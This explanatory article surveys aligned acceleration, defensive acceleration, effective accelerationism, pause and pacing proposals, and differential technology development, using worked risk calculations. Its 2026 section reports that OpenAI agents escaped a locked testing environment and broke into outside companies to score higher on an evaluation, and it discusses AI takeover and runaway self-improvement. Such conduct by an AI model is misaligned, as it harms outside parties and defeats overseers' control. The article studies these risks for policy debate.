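# Aligned acceleration (a/acc) and defensive acceleration (d/acc)

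## Unrestricted acceleration and slowdown: the two opposing positions

Aligned acceleration (a/acc) and defensive acceleration (d/acc) are two proposals from 2023 about how fast people should develop artificial intelligence and other powerful technologies. The Canadian musician Grimes proposed a/acc in a handful of posts and conversations. She wanted to speed up every kind of technology and greatly increase research on keeping AI under control. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed d/acc, which has since grown into a body of essays, projects and funding. He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people and to prefer those that do not concentrate power. Both were responding to an existing argument between people who wanted to build AI as fast as possible and people who wanted to slow or stop it.

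Much of that argument concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot easily tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such a system.

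How much an alignment failure matters depends on how capable the system is. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and several leading companies openly aim to build one. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another loss from which humanity could never recover, such as permanent rule by machines or a tyranny.

### Effective accelerationism

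The suffix "/acc" is short for accelerationism. The British theorist Benjamin Noys gave the word its current meaning around 2010, when he used it to criticise thinkers who held that the way to get past capitalism was to push it further. It became associated mainly with the philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s had described capital and technology as a single self-reinforcing process that people do not control and should not try to restrain. His online readers later put letters in front of the suffix to name their factions, a pattern others could reuse to name a stance on the speed of technology.

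Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in May 2022 with a Twitter post by Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and entrepreneur. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about AI. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published e/acc's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Its most widely read statement, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, came from outside the founding circle. Marc Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of Netscape and of a large venture capital firm, wrote the manifesto and listed both e/acc founders among the "patron saints" of his outlook. Buterin first set out d/acc in reply to him. Meyer (2023) summed up his own view of the manifesto in the headline *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’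 is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

The best argument for e/acc is that people will die waiting for treatments and safety improvements that AI could bring sooner. Andreessen holds that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and he considers deaths that happen because AI was held back a form of murder. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *What is up with e/acc* reports that most of the movement sees wanting to slow AI as similar to wanting to ban penicillin. Opponents of e/acc also acknowledge that delay can be deadly. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and now a leading advocate of slower progress, has written that his own father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

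Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would save ten million lives a year and that a pause would delay it by six months. The delay would then lead to five million deaths that AI would have prevented. To save as many lives in expectation, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the pause would have to lower the chance of human extinction by five million divided by eight billion, or about 0.06 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 3 percent needs to believe only that the pause would remove about a fiftieth of the risk. Someone who thinks a rogue AI vanishingly unlikely, as the same LessWrong participant says e/acc supporters do, will conclude that the pause would let five million people die for almost no benefit. Both would count the deaths from delay against a pause, but those deaths settle the question only for someone who already thinks that the danger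 is tiny or that the extra months would do nothing to reduce it.

Andreessen's second argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of what people want and what things cost is scattered among millions of people, and no planner can gather it. Market prices combine that knowledge, and in that sense Andreessen calls the market a form of intelligence. Applied to AI, the argument is that no regulator or committee of experts can foresee which uses will help and which will harm, so it is better to let many people try many things and keep what works. This is a fair point about uncertainty, and it counts against any confident plan, including plans to make AI safe by decree.

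Accelerationists also suspect the motives of some who call for regulation. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) retells the economists' story of American Prohibition, in which Baptists backed the ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers backed it because it made them rich. Andreessen's bootleggers are large AI companies that want licences and safety rules too costly for small rivals to meet. The losers would include start-ups and developers who release open weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with the hardware run and change a model. When Amodei asked for legislation in November 2026, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam replied that rules aimed at companies with armies of lawyers let those companies write the rules, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published on the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

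Events in 2026 complicate that suspicion. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI pointed out that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. If Bullock is right, a large incumbent used its influence to weaken oversight. Companies can then capture the rules under light regulation as well as heavy, so the danger of capture is not enough to determine how much regulation is desirable.

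E/acc supporters argue that competition can keep AI safe if governments do not. A company whose product harms its customers loses them to a rival, and if thousands of people and firms run AIs of similar strength, no single system can take over, because the others will notice and resist. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks the main division between the movement and its critics is over whether markets align AI on their own. However, markets punish harm to customers much better than harm to bystanders, and a crowd of equally strong AIs protects people only if defending takes no more resources than attacking. Analysts call the comparison between the resources needed for a successful attack and those needed to prevent it the offence-defence balance. If one group with an engineered virus can kill people faster than a million well-equipped neighbours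 can protect them, equal power does not help the neighbours.

The founders' own argument comes from physics. Jezos and bayeslord start from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies matter that an outside source keeps supplying with energy. His hypothesis, dissipative adaptation, is that such matter tends over time to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and giving off that energy, and that this may help to explain how life began. The founders extend the idea to intelligence and markets. They argue that living things capture energy to preserve and copy themselves, that intelligent ones capture more, and that markets joined to technology capture more still. In their view, the universe tends towards larger and smarter civilisations, and people should work towards them too. They also maintain, in passages quoted in Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*, that the engine of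 technology and capital "cannot be stopped".

The conclusion does not follow, even if England is right about the physics. The fact that nature tends toward an outcome does not show that the outcome is good. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* identifies this error as the naturalistic fallacy. Forest fires also release energy quickly, as would a planet of machines with no people on it, and thermodynamics gives no reason to prefer a flourishing human civilisation to that planet. According to the LessWrong commenter quoted above, Jezos believes that a world with less consciousness would have less value, so he would consider the planet worse if its machines lacked consciousness. But that belief is a moral premise that does not follow from the physics.

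The forum participant adds that, when pressed on this, e/acc supporters fall back on claiming that whoever fights the universe will lose. This argument is weak. If nothing could slow technology, nobody would need a movement to defend it. Societies have also held back particular technologies, such as human cloning, for decades. And even if nobody can halt a long-run trend, people could still affect how fast it moves and which inventions come first.

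### The case for slowing down

Advocates of a slowdown want to delay, pause or pace the development of the most powerful AI. They argue that trial and error can correct a mistake only if people survive it. A manufacturer can withdraw a harmful drug, but a superintelligence with the wrong goal might prevent anyone from switching it off. If it killed or permanently disempowered humanity, there would be no later attempt. Advocates therefore want builders to show that a system is safe before they build it, and they point out that nobody yet knows how to show this.

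The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made that idea a public demand. The institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, dated the open letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter, which more than 31,000 people have signed, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and products already on sale could continue.

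No leading laboratory paused. Amodei has since argued that a pause made little sense at the time because no one could say what to do with the extra months. He said the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a strong criticism of technical research in 2023, but it is not entirely fair to the letter. Its signatories wanted to use the time for shared safety protocols under independent audit, new regulatory authorities, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. Much of this is institution-building, which is slow and does not require a powerful model.

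By 2025 the campaign had shifted its target from the next model to superintelligence itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians of left and right. The institute later counted more than 130,000 signatories, though hardly any of them were in a position to slow AI development.

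That changed on 28 July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from employees of the leading AI companies. The published version had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 a few days later. They worried that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems would then build better successors at an increasing pace, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement, so that capability would outpace anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing this kind of development, but did not ask anyone to use the tools yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the signatories disagreed about much else.

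Employees of the most powerful AI companies need a government's help to slow down because their companies face what the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Even if two laboratories would rather both be careful than both rush, each does better by rushing, because it wins the market if the other is careful and avoids losing it if the other rushes. Both therefore end up rushing, which neither wanted. Supporters of e/acc believe competition keeps AI companies honest, while advocates of slowdown believe it puts honest companies at a disadvantage. Both can be right, because competition pushes companies to make products that their customers can rely on, but also to skip precautions that no customer will notice.

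The evidence that alignment remains unsolved became much more concrete that same month. A large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped a locked testing environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI development, and OpenAI paused some of its own training. In September, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

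The break-in is relevant to the e/acc hope that many AIs will check one another. According to Amodei, the agents instead acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. But these agents all came from one company and worked on one evaluation, so the case is weak evidence of how rival AIs with different owners would behave.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he had changed his mind because of the break-in and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step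 at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would clear the legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as these could be verified. He also now answered his own question about how extra time would be used. He thought current models were capable enough to study, and that another year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

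In a later essay, Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, Freedom Bunker reported. A slowdown of a year or two among democratic countries alone would use up that lead. He wants to keep it, so either China must slow down too or the United States must first widen the gap. Amodei pursues both options by calling for talks with Beijing and for keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Neither government welcomed the essay. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because whoever wins in AI wins, in his view, and China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

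### Ban, pause and pacing

People who want AI to slow down want rather different things, and a/acc and d/acc are closer to some of their positions than to others.

| Form of slowdown | What developers may not do | What lifts the limit | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Build or deploy a superintelligence | Nothing | Sanders and Casar |
| Conditional pause | Train systems beyond a set point | A date, a safety finding or new rules | Future of Life Institute |
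| Coordinated pacing | Advance faster than an agreed rate | The limit stays, and the rate can change | Amodei |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the ban in a bill in September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass Congress. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to twenty years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve. According to a summary of the bill reported in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is much broader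 than the usual one because it includes systems that only match human performance, and a strict regulator might apply it to systems not much more capable than those already on sale.

A conditional pause ends when its conditions are met, but those conditions are hard to specify. The 2023 letter set a minimum length and a list of tasks. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition that would end once two conditions were met. One is agreement among scientists, but no one has said who would certify it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a more precise design. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the work in question, and other developers pause related work once notified. Everyone resumes when adequate precautions are in place. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed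 that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. However, the scheme depends on the quality of the tests.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes pacing AI development rather than stopping or pausing it. He considers a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build AI first and because its benefits are large. He asks Congress for risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. As a first voluntary step, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

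The speed limit would bar a newly trained model from helping to build its successor for 60 to 90 days, while people study it. That would allow at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait, however quickly the AI can do research. (Anthropic's own rule, 14 days, would allow up to 26.) But it would not limit how much each generation could improve on the last. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI makes the related objection in Common Dreams that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. In the same report, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further. They argue that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so reviewing models case by case could let companies carry on as before, but with official approval. If they are right, the objection also weakens any conditional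 pause that relies on tests.

Other critics distrust the people who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's later call for binding law partly answers this objection, though Bullock's account of Anthropic's lobbying is a reason to wait to see which bills the company supports.

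Grimes, who debated the founders of e/acc, wants every technology to go faster, so a/acc conflicts with all three forms of slowdown. She shares the worry of pacing advocates that alignment research is falling behind, but she wants more research rather than more time. Buterin's d/acc leaves room for a conditional pause. He has proposed a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years in an emergency. A permanent ban fits d/acc much less well, because someone would have to police the world's large computers indefinitely, and Buterin distrusts concentrated power in both governments and companies.

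## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Buterin's d/acc draws on differential technological development, the older idea that protective technologies should arrive before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), partly because he doubted that bans would hold. The idea concerns the order in which technologies arrive, whereas accelerationists and advocates of a slowdown argue mainly about speed.

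Bostrom argued that somebody will probably build any technology that promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories. Governments act independently and see little of what happens in one another's laboratories, so bans get broken. Some violations do limited damage, as when a few factories go on making chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone. Bostrom thought people had more control over when technologies arrive than over whether they do. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

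The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as house locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, looked at past attempts to restrict technology and found that none worked completely. Bans worked best when the technology needed large, visible infrastructure, few people wanted it, and one authority could make and enforce the decision. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy and send abroad. Bans on human reproductive cloning have held, but Sandberg attributes this to very low demand, which makes cloning a poor precedent for AI.

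Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, the order may not be fixed. Many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, so luck and funding affect which comes first. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He argues that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed the voyages to the Americas.

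Markets sometimes get the order right without help. Nielsen's example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft because the danger fell on the passengers who bought the tickets. Markets respond poorly when harm falls on bystanders, or when it is slow, widely shared or hard to measure. A defence against an engineered virus protects people who never paid for it, so companies have too little reason to develop it early. Governments and philanthropists therefore have reason to pay for protection that customers would not buy in time.

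### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. The principle follows the example of climate policy, in which governments have promoted low-emission technologies to reduce the harm from other technologies. A peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, was published in 2024.

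In a summary of the preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues divide the relevant technologies into four classes. Risk-increasing technologies cause gradual harm or make a catastrophe possible. Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. Defensive technologies reduce the danger without modifying its source, as a vaccine does for a virus. Substitute technologies provide similar benefits at less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

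The classes differ in whose cooperation they need. A safety technology works only if the people who run the dangerous technology install it and use it properly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that military resentment delayed the locks for many years, and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros. Potential victims can often adopt a defensive technology without asking anyone, while a substitute needs customers to choose it. Alignment research produces safety technology because it changes the AI itself, so it doesn't protect anyone from a developer who ignores it. Vaccines and secure software would still help against that developer's AI if they are strong enough.

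### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous technology arrives in year 10, the protection against it arrives in year 20, and each unprotected year carries a 2 percent chance of disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster for all ten years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent, so the total risk is about 18 percent.

If all technology develops twice as fast from the start, the dangerous technology arrives in year 5 and the protective one in year 10. The gap shrinks to five years, and the risk falls to about 10 percent. Bringing only the protective technology forward by five years also leaves a five-year gap, so it reduces the risk by the same amount. Delaying both technologies by five years leaves the risk unchanged because the gap is still ten years.

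An accelerationist can fairly point out that in this example going faster works as well as reordering, and a general slowdown is useless. But going faster requires doubling the speed of all technology, whereas reordering moves one invention by five years. The example also assumes that the yearly risk stays at 2 percent when everything speeds up. If twice as many laboratories worked with the dangerous technology each year and the yearly risk rose to 4 percent, five unprotected years would carry a risk of about 18 percent, and the gain from going faster would disappear.

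The only danger considered so far comes from living in an unprotected world. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls this state hazard and credits Bostrom (2014) with distinguishing it from step hazard. State hazard adds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, so spending less time in that condition reduces it. Step hazard comes from advancing to something new, such as a stronger AI whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how well people have prepared rather than how fast they take the step.

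The example can also include a one-off transition risk when the dangerous technology arrives. This risk would be 40 percent with no preparation. Preparation starts in year 0 and halves the risk every five years, so the risk is 10 percent if the technology arrives in year 10. The last column combines both risks by multiplying the chances of surviving each.

| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Risk during the gap | Transition risk | Combined risk |
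|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 18% | 10% | 26% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Both five years later | Year 15 | Year 25 | 18% | 5% | 22% |
| Only protection five years earlier | Year 10 | Year 15 | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Only danger five years later | Year 15 | Year 20 | 10% | 5% | 14% |

Doubling the speed of everything no longer helps, because halving the time for preparation adds slightly more risk than shortening the gap removes. A general delay, which was useless before, now lowers the risk because people use the extra years to prepare. Delaying only the dangerous technology works best, since it both shortens the gap and allows more preparation, but it is also the measure most likely to fail if people evade the bans.

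An accelerationist might reply that preparation would speed up too. If people prepared twice as fast, the transition risk would stay at 10 percent and the combined risk would fall to 19 percent, which is as good as bringing the protection forward. However, all of the improvement would come from the shorter gap. A general speed-up cannot reduce the transition risk, and it increases that risk if any necessary part of the preparation, such as negotiating a treaty or watching how a system behaves over several years, takes as long as before.

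How someone classifies the danger from AI therefore affects how fast they want to develop it. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early could shorten other dangerous periods, such as the one between the first self-replicating weapons and the defences against them. Sandberg presents the same reasoning as a case for approaching AI both cautiously and quickly, but notes that AI safety researchers still dispute it. On this view, AI is a step that ends several dangerous states. If the step is very risky and the other states are only mildly dangerous, it is worth waiting a few more years to prepare.

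### What models of growth and risk add

Economists have asked the broader question of whether faster growth makes a catastrophe more or less likely over the whole future. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, from *Existential risk and growth* (2020), inventors can work on either ordinary technology or safety technology, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains. A larger economy faces more danger each year, all else equal. But as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption, so they become willing to give up more of it for safety. Under moderate assumptions, the yearly risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

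Humanity might then be living in what Aschenbrenner calls a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend heavily on preventing it. In the model, faster growth raises the risk at first but shortens the perilous period and improves the chance of long-run survival. However, if danger grows steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly, Aschenbrenner finds that it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe.

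*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) extended the argument to acceleration that does not favour protective technology over other sectors. It concluded that such acceleration usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, for two reasons. A faster civilisation spends less time at each level of technology, which is why the gap shrinks in the worked example. It also becomes wealthier sooner, and so becomes willing to pay for safety sooner. The paper allowed for exceptions where policy fails badly enough or where acceleration itself contributes directly to the danger. The 2025 version found that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth would make people both richer and safer.

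This is a much better defence of general acceleration than the physics e/acc's founders rely on, and anyone who thinks stagnation is safe should take it seriously. It still depends on societies buying safety as they get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent this. A country that pays for pandemic defences also protects countries that pay nothing, so each may wait for others to pay.

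The exception for danger caused by acceleration itself is especially relevant to AI. According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), running dangerous experiments sooner, with nothing else changed, leaves their total risk the same. Total risk rises if the yearly danger grows faster than the rate of experimentation. This would happen if a laboratory ran twice as many experiments and checked each one less carefully.

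A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what follows. Imagine a stretch of technological progress that takes ten years at today's speed and 10/s years at s times that speed. Existing technologies carry a hazard of 0.02 a year throughout. New experiments add 0.005 × s² a year, so that doubling the speed quadruples their yearly hazard. The total hazard over the stretch is

(10/s) × (0.02 + 0.005 × s²) = 0.2/s + 0.05 × s.

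If the total hazard is H, the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H). At today's speed, H is 0.25 and the probability is about 22 percent. Double that speed is the safest in this example, with H at its minimum of 0.20 and a probability of about 18 percent. At four times today's speed, the probability is back to 22 percent. The safest speed would be lower if existing technologies were less hazardous or experiments were more so. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the calculation cannot establish whether AI companies are now going too fast. It does show that an argument for growth in general does not automatically justify racing to build the most dangerous technologies.

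Gan summarises work by the economist Charles Jones on how much existential risk people should accept in exchange for possible growth from AI, and how much they should spend to reduce that risk. The answers depend largely on how much more wealth would benefit people who are already rich. If AI would make everyone's life 20 percent better and people cared only about their own lives, they would break even at a one-off extinction risk of about 17 percent, because a five-sixths chance of a life worth 1.2 times as much has the same expected value as life today. If the improvement were only 2 percent, they should accept a risk of at most about 2 percent. Anyone who also values future generations should set a lower limit if AI brings those generations no offsetting benefit.

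Gan applies the idea of sequence within a single AI company. His scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. A company at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI on the way. If the company slowed down without doing more safety research, it would still advance just as far, so the step hazard would not fall, and the extra months would add state hazard.

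Gan's alternative is for the company to put all its computing power into safety research for a while and then follow its original development path. Because the company's computing power quadruples in a year, after a one-year wait it can follow that path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, and it can use some of the rest for more safety work. Gan calculates that this could reduce the risk from 75 to 8 percent, while customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

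The result depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody knows. Gan assumes that a company using all its computing power for safety research could halve the danger about every three months. A regulator might want to limit the danger to roughly 1 percent a month, and also limit the delay to a year so that a rival cannot catch up. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can achieve both.

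### Can anyone tell which technologies will protect?

Differential development requires predicting what a technology will do before it exists, and people have been badly wrong about this. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg tells both stories and asks what hope anyone has if even Cold War censors could not recognise a weapon.

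He answers that prediction is sometimes feasible. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones long before anyone built them, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. People can also foresee dangers when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. For example, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use. Governments and companies know what such an attack would look like, so they are already working on encryption that would protect against it directly.

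Sandberg acknowledges that the effects of a technology are hardest to predict when it has many uses and long chains of consequences. AI is plainly such a technology. But some decisions about AI are less uncertain than others. Even if it is impossible to tell whether a more capable model will do more good than harm, it may be fairly clear that a reliable way to control it would help. Sandberg observes that people often disagree about whether a technology is good on balance but disagree less about what would make it safer.

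He also points out that protective projects do not need everyone to predict correctly. If ten funders each have an independent 50 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a useful vaccine, the chance that all ten reject it is about one in a thousand. Restraint is much more fragile, because one mistake is enough to defeat it. If ten laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous experiment for a safe one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. This is a good reason to have many independent funders of defence, but it helps only if the project really is protective. If a harmful technology merely looks protective, having many funders makes it more likely that one will fund it.

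Choosing which technologies to speed up only helps if someone can speed them up. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are poor examples to follow, because a superpower in an arms race spent a noticeable share of its budget on each. He prefers the example of solar power, which needed persistent support while it was still uncompetitive. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number shipped. Not every protective technology will follow such a curve. Solar panels improved through mass production, and funding may not help in the same way with a research problem that needs a new idea.

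The other general objection is that the same technology can both protect and threaten. Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s, which looks purely defensive. Nuclear powers deter each other by being able to retaliate, and a country that could block retaliation would have less to fear from striking first, so many analysts thought the shield would make nuclear war more likely. An attacker could use a vaccine to immunise his own side before releasing the disease. Implants that connect the brain to a computer might help people keep up with advanced AI, or let companies and governments influence what people think. Bostrom listed surveillance as a protective technology in 2002, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen also suspects that few people today would agree with Bostrom that work on superintelligence is protective.

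Nielsen considers this a major problem because funders already use the category to decide what to fund. He still keeps the category. Some cases are clear enough, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft. For the rest, he wants diverse, independent assessors to judge each technology and reassess it regularly, since work that once reduced risk may later increase it.

His examples also suggest asking whether everyone at risk can have the protection. The missile shield is dangerous because only one side has it, and the vaccine is useful to an attacker only while the victims cannot get it. The dual-use objection is therefore much weaker against protection that everyone can have than against protection that one government or company controls. Buterin's preference for technologies that spread power favours the safer kind. However, wide access does not make every technology safe.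 People who receive a vaccine cannot easily turn it into a weapon, but a general-purpose AI can help its users attack as well as defend.

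## Grimes's aligned acceleration (a/acc)

Grimes wanted to accelerate everything, and alignment research most of all, rather than choose which technologies to speed up and which to hold back. On 8 March 2023 (9 March in some time zones), she tentatively suggested the label "Aligned acceleration" on Twitter and asked for other ideas. She also asked how she could persuade people to pursue all "pillars of acceleration" and "simultaneously buff alignment research 1000x" (Uproxx, 2023). "Buff" is video-game slang for making something stronger.

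She did not name the pillars or say what should grow a thousandfold. A thousandfold increase in funding is a definite target, which a budget that doubled every year would reach in ten years. A thousandfold increase in progress is harder to interpret. If researchers would normally halve the risk from advanced AI every five years, then at a thousand times the pace they would halve it every two days. However many researchers there were, they could not work that fast, because they have to build on one another's results.

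Grimes's definition of alignment was also unusual because it concerned what people know, while the usual definitions concern what the AI does. She meant a better understanding of what is happening inside "the computer mind", or of how to optimise it "to at least not shorten the life span of bio consciousness too early". The technical sense concerns the intentions of an AI's designers or users. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, which is critical of the field, describes a more ambitious goal of fitting AI to the values of humanity.

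An AI could meet one of Grimes's aims without being aligned in the technical sense, or be aligned in that sense and still work against her aims. If researchers could read an AI's plans perfectly and found that it meant to deceive them, they would have the understanding Grimes asked for, but the AI would still be technically misaligned. An AI that ignored its instructions but left every living thing alone would also be misaligned, though it would do none of the harm she wanted to prevent. And an AI that faithfully helped a terrorist engineer a virus would be doing what its user intended, but it would shorten many lives.

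The advantage of her definition is that people who disagree about whose values an AI should follow can still agree that it should not kill them. But the definition sets a very low standard for the future, and "too early" allows biological consciousness to end eventually without specifying when that would be acceptable.

Grimes added that it was worth discussing how to make alignment happen faster or improve its "synchronization" with AI development. These are different policies, because synchronization could mean making AI developers wait, while faster alignment research need not affect them.

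### The conversation with the founders of e/acc

On 12 March 2023, Grimes joined a live audio discussion on Twitter with bayeslord and Verdon, who was still anonymous as Beff Jezos. A listener's rough notes, posted on diyhpl.us as *grimes v. e/acc*, are a better guide to what the speakers argued than to their exact words. The notes do not mention a/acc, although Grimes had suggested the label only days earlier.

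Grimes told the founders that she agreed with them about most things and opposed "doomers", their name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Her main complaint was about e/acc's rhetoric. The founders had written their jokes and slogans for a small circle, but the public had begun to read them, and talk of how futile it was to try to stop the acceleration was frightening people. She thought this fear would lead to the government regulation that e/acc opposed. She said she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to push for top-down rules and wanted the leading developers to regulate themselves.

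She also asked the founders to mock Eliezer Yudkowsky less. Yudkowsky, a researcher, argues that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Grimes did not share his pessimism, but she thought the mockery was making it embarrassing to discuss safety at all. At parties, people now apologised at length before suggesting that someone should try to understand how AI systems work.

Her minimum request was that people understand the machine mind before they rushed ahead. She said she did not know enough to recommend anything technical beyond interpretability. Her moral argument was that most people did not know what AI developers were doing and had never consented to it. Taken strictly, this would count against almost every major invention. Nobody asked the public's permission for the printing press, which Grimes herself cited as worth having despite the harm it caused. The argument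 is stronger against a technology that might kill the people who did not consent.

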